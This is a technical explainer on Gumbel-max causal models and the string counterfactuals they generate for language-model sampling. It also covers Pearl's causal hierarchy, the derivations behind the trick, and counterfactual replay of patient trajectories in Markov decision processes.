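# Gumbel-max causal models of language model sampling and the string counterfactuals they generate

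## Token sampling, interventions and counterfactuals

A Gumbel-max causal model of a language model describes how the model produces text, with the randomness kept in separate variables. Language models generate text by randomly sampling one token, or small piece of text, after another. Separating the randomness lets one ask what a particular string would have been if the model or its prompt had been different but the random values had been the same. The observed string is called the factual string, and the string that would have been produced is called the counterfactual string. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) independently applied the idea to language models. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*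 (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) had already applied it to simulated hospital patients. The name comes from the Gumbel-max trick, which samples from a set of options by adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to each option's score and taking the option with the largest sum.

Some of the interest in string counterfactuals comes from people who edit models. A researcher may change some of a model's weights so that it places the Louvre in Rome, and then want to know what else the edit changed. Comparing text generated before and after the edit is a poor test, because two runs of the same model also differ. To see how the edit affected a particular sentence, the researcher has to hold the randomness in sampling fixed.

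### How a language model draws its text

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, symbols, and special signals such as the one that ends a text. Its vocabulary is the fixed set of tokens it can produce. From the prompt and whatever text already follows it, a neural network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

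$$p(w) = \frac{e^{\ell(w)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell(v)}},$$

where $\ell(w)$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the probabilities come out at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities where they were.

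A sampler then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the sampler draws the end token. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability of drawing the end token after them.

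The draw is the only random step in this loop. The network is a deterministic function, so the same text always yields the same logits. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how much the draw affects the output. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, while a temperature close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the top token. At zero, the prompt alone determines the output, but Chatzi and colleagues point to evidence that models perform worse when they have to produce tokens deterministically.

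The probabilities don't determine how the sampler draws a token. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes one standard method, inverse-transform sampling. The computer generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. It lays the tokens end to end along a line of length 1, each on a segment as long as its probability, and returns the token whose segment contains the number. In the three-token example, A covers the stretch from 0 to 0.7, B the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9, and C the rest, so the number 0.75 produces B. Many other methods also produce B with probability 0.2, and for most purposes it doesn't matter which one is used.

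### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, that computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term:

$$V_i = f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i,\; U_i).$$

The noise terms $U_i$ are the exogenous noise. Their values come from outside the model, according to some probability distribution, and once they have values the equations settle everything else. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others alone. (Some papers, including that of Ravfogel and colleagues, use the name structural equation model for the same thing.)

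*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a small medical example to show what such a model can do. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Resistance is hidden, but one symptom occurs only in resistant people, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients who show that symptom.

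The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about such a system into three levels. The first, association, concerns what we observe. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks excellent. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when we change the system. Replacing the doctors' equation with "everyone gets the drug" yields a survival rate of 25%, while "no one gets it" yields 40%. The drug therefore harms the population on average, and it looked good only because the doctors chose the right patients for it.

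The third level is the counterfactual. A particular patient went without the drug and died. Would this patient have lived with it? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps, which he called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise. Most resistant people show the symptom and get the drug, so a patient who went untreated and died is probably not resistant. The probability of resistance drops from 25% to about 2%.
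2. Change the model. Replace the equation for treatment with "this patient gets the drug".
3. Recompute. With the drug exactly the resistant patients live, so the patient would have survived with a probability of about 2%.

The intervention is the same one that gave 25% earlier. The answer changed because the first step carries over what the actual outcome revealed about this patient. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, a 2026 paper, describes interventional questions as forward-looking, about outcomes that have yet to happen, and counterfactual questions as backward-looking, about outcomes that already have. Experiments cannot answer counterfactual questions because, as *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, points out, researchers cannot rerun a drug trial without the drug on the people they already treated.

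### Why sampling again answers a different question

A language model fits this scheme easily. Write $s_{t-1}$ for the text so far, prompt included. Chatzi and colleagues split each step into two equations,

$$d_t = f_D(s_{t-1}), \qquad w_t = f_T(d_t, U_t),$$

where $f_D$ is the network, $d_t$ is its list of token probabilities, $f_T$ is the sampler and $U_t$ is the noise at step $t$. The new token $w_t$ goes onto the end of the text and the next step begins. Editing the model's weights replaces $f_D$. So does steering, which means adjusting the network's internal activations while it runs. Changing the prompt replaces the starting text. In each case there is an original model and a changed model, and if both receive the same values $U_1, U_2, \dots$, each produces exactly one string.

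Suppose an edit changes the three-token probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the original model had produced A. Over many runs, the changed model will produce A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. These percentages answer the interventional question of what the changed model tends to write. They would be the same if the original token had been B or C, because the calculation doesn't use the observed A and so skips the first of Pearl's steps. Ravfogel and colleagues write that interventions only let one "sample unrelated new observations".

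The problem is clearer when an edit leaves the probabilities unchanged at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The first run gave A, but a second run gives something other than A 30% of the time. It would be a mistake to attribute that difference to the edit, because it comes entirely from random sampling.

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate this with a response that gives blue as the model's favorite color and then calls it the color of the sea. Resampling from the text up to "blue" may well produce a different continuation, such as thanks for the question. The same can happen when "purple" replaces "blue", so a reader cannot tell whether the new color affected the continuation. In the counterfactual version, the sampler's noise is also kept the same, and the response goes on to call purple the color of lavender, with the same sentence structure but a detail that fits the new color.

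Reusing the computer's random seed is not enough to get this result because, as they note, the inputs in these cases have different numbers of tokens, so the random numbers no longer line up with the right steps.

### Two tokens and more than one mechanism

"The same noise" does not have one clear meaning, as an example with two tokens shows. Suppose the original model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the changed model gives them 0.7 and 0.3 (Chatzi and colleagues also use these numbers). If the original model has produced A, whether the changed model would have produced A too depends on what "the same noise" means.

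Suppose a single number $U$, uniform between 0 and 1, determines the output of both models. The original model outputs A when $U$ is below 0.6, and the changed model outputs A when $U$ is below 0.7. The original model output A, so $U$ is below 0.6. It is therefore also below 0.7, and the changed model is certain to output A too. If the original model had output B, $U$ would be between 0.6 and 1. A quarter of that range is below 0.7, so the changed model would output A with probability 0.25. Oberst and Sontag give a mechanism of this kind for outcomes with two values.

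Suppose instead that the original model and the changed model use independent random numbers, $U_1$ and $U_2$. If the original model produced A, then $U_1$ was below 0.6, but this gives no information about $U_2$. The changed model therefore produces A with probability 0.7, whether the original model produced A or B.

The changed model could also use the same number $U$ but output A when $U$ is at least 0.3. The original model outputs A when $U$ is below 0.6, and half of that range is at least 0.3. So if the original model output A, the changed model also outputs A with probability 0.5.

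| Mechanism | A under both models | A turns into B | B turns into A | B under both models | Chance that an observed A stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared number | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Independent numbers | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| Shared number, opposite ends | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.5 |

In every row, the original model produces A with probability 0.6 (the sum of the first two columns of numbers) and the changed model produces it with probability 0.7 (the sum of the first and third). Each row is a coupling, a joint distribution over two outcomes that leaves the distribution of each outcome unchanged. Under any of the three mechanisms, a million runs of the original model would contain about 600,000 As, and a million runs of the changed model about 700,000. Other interventions don't distinguish the mechanisms either, because all three can produce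 A with whatever probability the new model assigns to it. The mechanisms differ only in the probabilities they give to pairs of outcomes from the same draw. Any single run produces only one outcome of the pair, so neither observation nor experiment can tell the mechanisms apart.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For almost every SCM, in the measure-theoretic sense, facts at a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy are not enough to answer every question at a higher one. In the example above, the chance that A stays cannot fall below 0.5, because A is so common under both models that the cases where each gives A must overlap. Beckers uses a similar two-valued model to show that in general the counterfactual probability can be as low as 0 or as high as 1. Both are possible when, for example, A has probability 0.4 before the change and 0.5 after it.

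The choice of mechanism matters even more over a whole string. Suppose a string consists of ten A tokens, and a change to the model raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.7 at each step, regardless of the earlier tokens. The string always stays the same if the original and changed models share one random number per step, but only about 3% of the time if their numbers are independent, even though the change made every token more likely. Someone measuring the damage done by an edit would therefore report none with shared numbers and a great deal with independent ones. At temperature zero the choice does not matter, because sampling involves no noise and running the changed model once gives the counterfactual.

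An engineer can answer a counterfactual question by recording the random number that the sampler used, but the answer is specific to that sampling code. Different code with identical probabilities would give a different answer. Someone who has only the finished text has no recorded number to use.

The mechanism therefore has to come from somewhere other than the data, and researchers disagree about where. Beckers argues that running the model again on the new prompt is a legitimate counterfactual, which gives the same probabilities as using independent random numbers for the two prompts. Ravfogel and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues want the counterfactual to depend on the observed token, and they choose Gumbel noise partly for its counterfactual stability. This property means that the outcome switches to another token only if the intervention multiplies that token's probability by a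 larger factor than the observed token's.

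## The Gumbel-max trick and the noise behind an observed outcome (1927 to 2014)

The idea of treating a choice as the largest of several noisy scores comes from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he supposed that each specimen sets off what he called a discriminal process in the observer, and that one specimen seems better than another because the two processes differ, "at least on this occasion". In *Psychophysical Analysis*, published the same year, he explained that he wanted a term "as noncommittal as possible" because the nature of the process did not matter to the theory.

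In the simplest version of the theory, each object has a fixed value plus random noise, and the person picks the object with the largest sum. Thurstone tentatively assumed that the noise was normally distributed. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes his suggestion that triangular and other distributions "might be tried".

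In a 1959 monograph, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce constrained choice probabilities directly, without assuming a hidden process behind them. His Choice Axiom implies that each option $i$ has a positive number $v_i$, and that the probability of choosing $i$ from any set is $v_i$ divided by the sum of the numbers in that set. If three options have the numbers 7, 2 and 1, people choose them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first option becomes unavailable, the other two get 2/3 and 1/3, so their ratio is still two to one. With $v_i = e^{\ell_i}$, Luce's rule is the softmax function.

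Luce noticed that his axiom and Thurstone's theory made almost the same predictions for choices between two options. He asked whether some other noise distribution would make them agree exactly, including for larger sets. Holman and Marley found one, the double exponential distribution, now usually called the Gumbel distribution. Yellott later proved that no other distribution works once people also choose among three options. As Yellott remarks, Thurstone would in effect have discovered the Choice Axiom if he had picked the Gumbel distribution in 1927. He was unlikely to think of it, because it became prominent in statistics only in 1928, when Fisher and Tippett showed that it is one of three possible limits for the maximum of a long sequence of random values.

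### The Gumbel distribution

A Gumbel variable $G$ with location $\mu$ falls below $x$ with probability

$$F_\mu(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)}\right),$$

and the derivative of this function is its density,

$$f_\mu(x) = e^{-(x-\mu)} \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)}\right).$$

The standard Gumbel has location $\mu = 0$. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) gives the mean as $\mu + 0.577$, where 0.577 is Euler's constant, and the variance as $\pi^2/6$, which makes the standard deviation about 1.28. The distribution has a long right tail, so a standard Gumbel value exceeds 3 about 5% of the time but almost never falls below −2.

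A computer can produce a Gumbel value from a number $U$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Setting $F_\mu(x) = U$ and solving for $x$ gives $x = \mu - \log(-\log U)$.

What makes this distribution so convenient is how it behaves when several such variables compete. Take independent Gumbel variables with locations $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots$ and write $Z = \sum_i e^{\ell_i}$. The probability that all of them fall below $x$ is the product of their separate probabilities:

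$$\prod_i \exp\left(-e^{\ell_i - x}\right) = \exp\left(-Z e^{-x}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x - \log Z)}\right).$$

The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution function, with location $\log Z$, the log of the sum of the exponentiated locations. So the largest of the variables also follows a Gumbel distribution. Maddison, in *Gumbel Machinery*, calls this multiplication rule the keystone for understanding Gumbels, and most of the results below follow from it.

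### Proof of the Gumbel-max trick

The trick draws a token by adding independent standard Gumbel noise $G_i$ to each token's logit $\ell_i$ and taking the token with the largest noisy score $Y_i = \ell_i + G_i$. In the three-token example, the logits are 1.95 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. If the noise values are −0.40, 1.30 and 0.50, the noisy scores are 1.55, 1.99 and 0.50, and the sampler outputs B. The claim is that over many draws the sampler outputs A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, exactly matching the softmax probabilities.

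The proof starts with one token, $k$, and one value, $x$. Token $k$ wins with the noisy score $x$ if its own score equals $x$ and all the other scores are below $x$. The noise values are independent, so the density of this event is a product:

$$f_{\ell_k}(x) \prod_{j \neq k} F_{\ell_j}(x) = e^{\ell_k - x} \exp\left(-e^{\ell_k - x}\right) \prod_{j \neq k} \exp\left(-e^{\ell_j - x}\right).$$

The product on the right covers every token except $k$, and the factor just before it is the missing one. Together they make the full product from the multiplication rule, so the expression simplifies to

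$$e^{\ell_k - x} \exp\left(-Z e^{-x}\right).$$

Token $k$ can win with any score, so the next step is to integrate over all $x$. Substituting $s = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into an elementary one:

$$P(k \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty e^{\ell_k} e^{-Zs}\, ds = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{Z}.$$

This is the softmax probability of $k$, which completes the proof.

This mechanism produces Luce's constant ratios. Removing A from the vocabulary doesn't change the logits or the noise of B and C, so the same argument applies to them, and B beats C two times out of three. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before adding the noise produces the same winner as leaving the logits unchanged and multiplying the noise by $T$.

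With only two tokens, the trick reduces to the mechanism from the earlier example, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, in which both models share a single uniform number. Only the difference between the two noise values, $G_B - G_A$, matters, and it follows the logistic distribution because the values are independent standard Gumbels. Passing this difference through the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ therefore gives a uniform number between 0 and 1, and A is chosen exactly when that number is below A's probability. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026) derive this equivalence in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, and use a separate noise value for each option when there are three or more.

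### Why the winning score is independent of the winner

The proof contains a second result. Multiplying and dividing the simplified density by $Z$ splits it into two factors:

$$e^{\ell_k - x} \exp\left(-Z e^{-x}\right) = \underbrace{\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{Z}}_{\text{probability that } k \text{ wins}} \times \underbrace{Z e^{-x} \exp\left(-Z e^{-x}\right)}_{\text{density of a Gumbel at } \log Z}.$$

The joint density is a product of two factors, one for the winning token and one for the winning score, so the token and the score are independent. Someone who learns that the winning score was unusually high therefore learns nothing about which token won.

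The winning score is independent of which token wins, even though A has a much higher logit than C. Huijben and colleagues illustrate this with arrivals at a poster presentation. On average, eight students and two professors arrive per hour, at random moments and independently of each other. The first person to arrive is a student with probability 0.8. The arrivals have the same distribution if ten people arrive per hour on average and each is independently a student with probability 0.8 or a professor with probability 0.2. The second description makes it clear that the time of the first arrival does not depend on whether that person is a student or a professor.

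A Gumbel contest is this kind of race on a different scale. If $Y_i$ is a noisy score, then $e^{-Y_i}$ behaves like the waiting time until the first arrival of type $i$, when arrivals of that type come at a rate of $e^{\ell_i}$ per hour. The largest score corresponds to the shortest wait. In the example, A, B and C arrive at rates of 7, 2 and 1 per hour. The first arrival comes after six minutes on average, and this average is the same whether A, B or C comes first, even though C seldom does.

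### From the winner back to the noise

Now suppose we know the token but not the noise. Many combinations of noise values would have produced the same token, so we can recover only a probability distribution over them. A crude way to sample from this distribution is to redraw the noise for all the tokens until the observed token wins, then keep that last set. Maddison includes a few lines of code that do this. The procedure is correct but slow for unlikely tokens. On average, it takes ten attempts for a token with probability 0.1 and a million for a token with probability one in a million.

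The independence result provides a direct method. The joint density of all the noisy scores, together with the event that $k$ won, is $f_{\ell_k}(y_k) \prod_{j \neq k} f_{\ell_j}(y_j)$ wherever every $y_j$ is at most $y_k$, and zero elsewhere. Multiplying and dividing by $F_{\ell_j}(y_k)$ for each losing token $j$ gives

$$\left[ f_{\ell_k}(y_k) \prod_{j \neq k} F_{\ell_j}(y_k) \right] \times \prod_{j \neq k} \frac{f_{\ell_j}(y_j)}{F_{\ell_j}(y_k)}.$$

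The expression in brackets is the density from the proof, with $y_k$ in place of $x$. It equals the probability that $k$ wins times the density of a Gumbel at $\log Z$. To condition on $k$ having won, divide by that probability:

$$p(y_1, y_2, \dots \mid k \text{ won}) = f_{\log Z}(y_k) \prod_{j \neq k} \frac{f_{\ell_j}(y_j)}{F_{\ell_j}(y_k)}, \qquad y_j \leq y_k.$$

Each fraction on the right is the density of a truncated Gumbel, which is an ordinary Gumbel distribution cut off above $y_k$ and rescaled to integrate to 1. The formula gives a three-step procedure.

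1. Draw the winning score $M$ from a Gumbel with location $\log Z$. This is the noisy score of the observed token.
2. For every other token $j$, draw a noisy score from a Gumbel with location $\ell_j$, truncated at $M$.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its noisy score. What remains is its noise.

The second step needs a way to draw from a truncated Gumbel. Its distribution function is $F_{\ell_j}(y)/F_{\ell_j}(M)$ for $y$ up to $M$. Set this equal to a uniform number $U$ and take logarithms, which gives $e^{-(y-\ell_j)} = e^{-(M-\ell_j)} - \log U$. Solving for $y$ yields

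$$y = \ell_j - \log\left(e^{-(M-\ell_j)} - \log U\right).$$

Since $-\log U$ is positive, $y$ always comes out below $M$. When $U$ is close to 1 the score lies just under the maximum, and when $U$ is close to 0 it lies far below. The formula also has a reading in terms of waiting times. Rearranged, it becomes

$$e^{-y} = e^{-M} + \frac{-\log U}{e^{\ell_j}},$$

so the losing token arrives at the winner's arrival time plus a fresh wait at its own usual rate. Arrivals of this kind have no memory. If no professor has come by the time the first student does, the expected further wait for a professor is the same as it was at the start.

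Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014), in *A\* Sampling*, built this top-down way of drawing Gumbels into a general algorithm. They wanted to extend the Gumbel-max trick to continuous distributions, which have infinitely many options, so an algorithm cannot draw noise for every one. Theirs draws the largest value and its position first. It then splits the remaining options into two groups, draws the largest value in each from a Gumbel truncated at the maximum of the group just split, and continues downwards. The algorithm never has to compute most of the noise exactly, since an upper bound is enough to rule an option out. They describe the independence of the maximum and the winner as well known, but include a proof. For a vocabulary of tokens, the sampler can skip the splitting and draw all the losing scores directly, each truncated at the winning score. Ravfogel and colleagues do this at every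 position of a string and call it hindsight Gumbel sampling.

In the three-token example with C observed, the exponentiated logits for A, B and C are 7, 2 and 1, so $Z$ is 10 and $\log Z$ is 2.30. If the three uniform numbers in a draw are all 0.5, the winning score is $2.30 - \log(-\log 0.5)$, or 2.67, and the truncated Gumbel formula gives A a score of 1.78 and B a score of 0.88. Subtracting the logits leaves noise values of −0.16 for A, 0.18 for B and 2.67 for C. Another draw would give different noise values, but C would still win.

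As a result, an intervention that doesn't change the logits doesn't change the token either. Sinnott and colleagues prove this as a corollary for their own causal models. If the noise were sampled again, the token could change even with the same logits.

### Unlikely tokens and large noise values

The noise of the observed token $k$ is $M - \ell_k$. Since $M$ follows a Gumbel with location $\log Z$, the noise follows a Gumbel with location

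$$\log Z - \ell_k = -\log \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{Z} = -\log p(k).$$

The quantity $-\log p(k)$ is the token's surprisal, a standard measure of how unexpected an outcome is. It is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the probability shrinks. For C, which has probability 0.1, it is 2.30. The noise behind an observed C therefore averages $0.58 + 2.30 = 2.88$, whereas unconditioned Gumbel noise averages 0.58 and exceeds 2.88 only about 5% of the time.

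The winning score has the same distribution whichever token wins, so a winning token with a lower logit must have a larger noise value on average. C's logit is 1.95 below A's and 0.69 below B's, so with ordinary noise values C would usually lose to one of them. A has the highest logit and can win with ordinary noise, so observing A reveals little about its noise value.

The averages for all three tokens are as follows.

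| Observed token | Noise of A | Noise of B | Noise of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| B | −0.26 | 2.19 | 0.32 |
| C | −0.26 | 0.17 | 2.88 |

A token's noise averages 0.58 over all draws, so its average when the token wins determines its average when it loses. A's noise averages 0.93 in the 70% of draws that A wins, so it must average −0.26 in the other 30%. This average is the same whether B or C wins, because the cut-off $M$ has the same distribution in both cases. A's defeat is informative because A usually wins. C usually loses, so a defeat lowers its average noise only from 0.58 to 0.32.

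Dinh (2016), in *gumbel max*, arrived at the same shift geometrically, after a colleague asked whether one could infer the Gumbel values behind an observed category. He worked with the uniform numbers that generate the noise. For three tokens, these are the coordinates of a point in a unit cube. The cube divides into three regions, one for each token that could win, and the volume of each region is the probability that its token wins. Once the winner is known, the point is equally likely to be anywhere in its region.

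C's region consists of the points where $u_A \leq u_C^7$ and $u_B \leq u_C^2$. The other two numbers satisfy both conditions 0.2% of the time if $u_C$ is 0.5 and 63% of the time if it is 0.95. Nearly all of the region therefore lies where $u_C$ is close to 1, which is where the Gumbel noise is large. Given that C won, $u_C$ has the same distribution as the largest of ten independent uniform numbers, with an average of 0.91.

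Observing the token shifts the distribution of its noise but leaves the standard deviation at 1.28. The noise behind an observed C is probably large, but it could be 2 or 5. An inferred set of noise values is therefore one of many possible samples, and another sample may lead to a different counterfactual.

The changed model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Taking the logarithms of these probabilities as logits and adding the set of noise values inferred above gives −1.37 for A, −0.33 for B and 0.37 for C. C has the highest total, so it is selected again, although the changed model makes B six times as likely as C.

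## Counterfactual trajectories in Markov decision processes (2019)

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a series of decisions whose results are partly random. At each step, an agent takes an action and the system moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a hospital, the state might be a patient's vital signs and the action a choice of treatment. Some steps bring a reward, such as +1 for a discharge or −1 for a death. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

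Off-policy evaluation uses trajectories recorded under one policy to estimate how well another would do. It matters in medicine because testing a new treatment policy on patients is dangerous. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Another fits an MDP to the records and simulates new patients. Both methods can give misleading estimates. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes doctors who treat the sickest patients most aggressively. If the records omit how sick each patient was, treatment looks deadly, and the evaluation may favor never treating anyone. Some studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, assigned a high value to giving no drugs at all.

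These methods also return only an average. Oberst and Sontag asked whether a particular patient who died under the doctors' care would have lived under the learned policy. They compare this question to malpractice law, where a claimant must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach. They asked it to choose which records a physician should read when checking a learned policy.

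Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, had already written decision processes as SCMs and replayed inferred noise under a new policy. They tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which the player sees only a small part of the board at a time. Starting layouts simulated from scratch were often unsolvable, which made estimates of a policy's performance inaccurate. Layouts inferred from complete recorded games gave accurate estimates. Each move in Sokoban has only one possible result, so the experiment did not need a rule for how noise selects among several possible next states. Their appendix uses inverse-transform sampling for the general case. Oberst and Sontag had to choose a mechanism because a patient can respond to a drug in more than one way.

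### Replaying a patient's noise

They chose the Gumbel-max trick, with states in place of tokens:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s}\left[\log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + G_{s,t}\right].$$

Here $P(s \mid S_t, A_t)$ is the probability of moving to state $s$, and each possible next state has its own Gumbel noise value at each time step. A new policy changes the action $A_t$, and therefore which list of probabilities enters the equation, but the transition probabilities themselves stay the same.

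The procedure has three steps.

1. For each recorded step, draw noise values that would have led from the recorded state and action to the recorded next state. The top-down method of Maddison and colleagues does this, and it can treat every step separately.
2. Return to the patient's initial state and let the new policy choose an action. Add the inferred noise for that step to the new log-probabilities, and move to the state with the largest sum.
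3. Continue to the end of the trajectory, then repeat with a fresh draw of the noise to see how much the answer varies.

As with tokens, the outcome cannot change while the probabilities stay the same, so the replay can differ from the record only after the new policy first takes a different action than the doctors did.

For the average, the replay makes no difference if the model is correct. Oberst and Sontag prove that the counterfactual rewards, averaged over recorded trajectories, equal the new policy's expected reward:

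$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{old}}\; \mathbb{E}_{u \mid \tau}\left[R(\tau_{\text{new}}(u))\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded trajectory, $u$ is noise inferred from it, and $\tau_{\text{new}}(u)$ is the replay. The reason is that noise inferred from many randomly generated trajectories has, taken together, the same distribution as noise drawn from scratch. The replay therefore divides the estimated gain from the new policy among individual patients. A different mechanism would divide the same total differently.

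*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows that a replay can also lose its connection to the recorded patient partway through. Suppose the new policy has brought the patient to a point where none of the possible next states could have followed the recorded state and action. Those states would have been ruled out in the recorded step whatever their noise was, so the record carries no information about their noise, and the new step is an ordinary simulation. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the search for better policies to trajectories that the record still influences.

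### Why the order of the options matters in inverse-transform sampling

Inverse-transform sampling would have been simpler, since it needs only one uniform random number per step. But Oberst and Sontag object that its counterfactuals depend on how the options are ordered along the unit interval.

The three-token example, with probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) before the change and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) after it, shows the problem. Suppose the original model produced C. If the order is A, B, C, the random number was between 0.9 and 1. C covers the same interval under the changed model, so the output is always still C. If the order is A, C, B, the random number was between 0.7 and 0.8. Under the changed model, B covers the interval from 0.4 to 1, so the output always changes to B.

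The order of the tokens is arbitrary, and no data could distinguish the two orders, but switching between them changes the answer from certainly C to certainly not C. With only two tokens, the order doesn't matter, because reversing the line gives a mirror image with the same counterfactuals.

Oberst and Sontag give a stranger example with four outcomes. The second outcome was observed, and an intervention changes the probabilities from (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5). With the outcomes in numerical order, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, a range that corresponds to the third outcome after the intervention. The counterfactual outcome is therefore the third, even though the intervention did not change the second outcome's probability and made the third less likely. If the last two outcomes swap places in the order, the counterfactual outcome is the fourth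 instead.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag wanted a condition that would rule out switches like the one from the second outcome to the third. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the original intervention and $q_i$ its probability under the new one. An SCM is counterfactually stable if, whenever $i$ was observed,

$$\frac{q_i}{p_i} \geq \frac{q_j}{p_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{counterfactual outcome is } j \mid i \text{ observed}) = 0$$

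for every other outcome $j$ and every pair of interventions. In the four-outcome example, the second outcome's ratio is 1 and the third's is 0.83, so the switch is forbidden. A switch to the fourth, whose ratio is 2.5, is allowed. If the observed outcome has the largest ratio of all, it is certain to stay.

Stability extends monotonicity, an older condition for two outcomes. If a treatment raises the overall chance of survival, monotonicity requires that nobody who would survive without the treatment would die with it. Stability implies this because the treatment raises the probability of survival and lowers the probability of death, so survival has the larger ratio and cannot switch to death.

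For two outcomes, monotonicity is enough to fix the counterfactual probabilities. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that if treatment was assigned independently of other causes, the probability that a treated survivor needed the treatment is

$$\frac{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{treated}) - P(\text{survives} \mid \text{untreated})}{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{treated})}.$$

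With survival rates of 0.7 and 0.6, that is one in seven. The two-token mechanism with one shared random number gives the same answer. The changed model produces A in 70% of draws, and one in seven of those draws produced B before the change.

The proof that the Gumbel-max mechanism is stable takes two inequalities. If $i$ was observed, then

$$\log p_i + G_i > \log p_j + G_j.$$

If the counterfactual outcome is $j$, then with the same noise

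$$\log q_j + G_j > \log q_i + G_i.$$

Adding the two cancels the noise and leaves $\log p_i + \log q_j > \log p_j + \log q_i$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

So a switch from $i$ to $j$ can occur only if $j$'s probability grew by a larger factor than $i$'s, as stability requires. This argument assumes only that each outcome keeps its own noise value. The Gumbel distribution is needed so that each outcome is sampled with the correct probability.

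With three or more outcomes, stability does not determine every counterfactual. In the three-token example, the ratios are 0.43 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. B has the largest ratio, so an observed B always stays B. A has the smallest, so neither B nor C can switch to A. All of A's new probability of 0.3 must therefore come from draws that were already A, and an observed A stays A with probability 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. For an observed C, stability allows any probability of staying C from 0 to 1. Both line orders satisfy stability for this pair of distributions, although they violate it for others.

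Oberst and Sontag knew of no mechanism besides Gumbel-max that was stable and could represent every discrete distribution, and they left open whether one exists. Later authors have disputed both whether the mechanism is unique and whether stability is desirable. The approach remains common in research on MDPs. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) call stability a standard assumption and note that methods with a fixed causal model typically use Gumbel-max.

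### The probability that an outcome stays the same

With Gumbel noise, the probability that an observed outcome $i$ survives the intervention has a closed form:

$$P(i \text{ stays} \mid i \text{ observed}) = \frac{1}{p_i} \cdot \frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(\dfrac{p_j}{p_i}, \dfrac{q_j}{q_i}\right)}.$$

Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derive the second factor, which is the probability that $i$ wins both before and after the change. Outcome $i$ beats a rival $j$ before the change if $G_i - G_j$ exceeds $\log(p_j/p_i)$, and after the change if it exceeds $\log(q_j/q_i)$. To win both times, it has to clear only the higher of these two thresholds. The event is therefore the same as winning a single Gumbel contest in which $i$ has logit 0 and each rival $j$ has the logit

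$$\log \max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i}, \frac{q_j}{q_i}\right).$$

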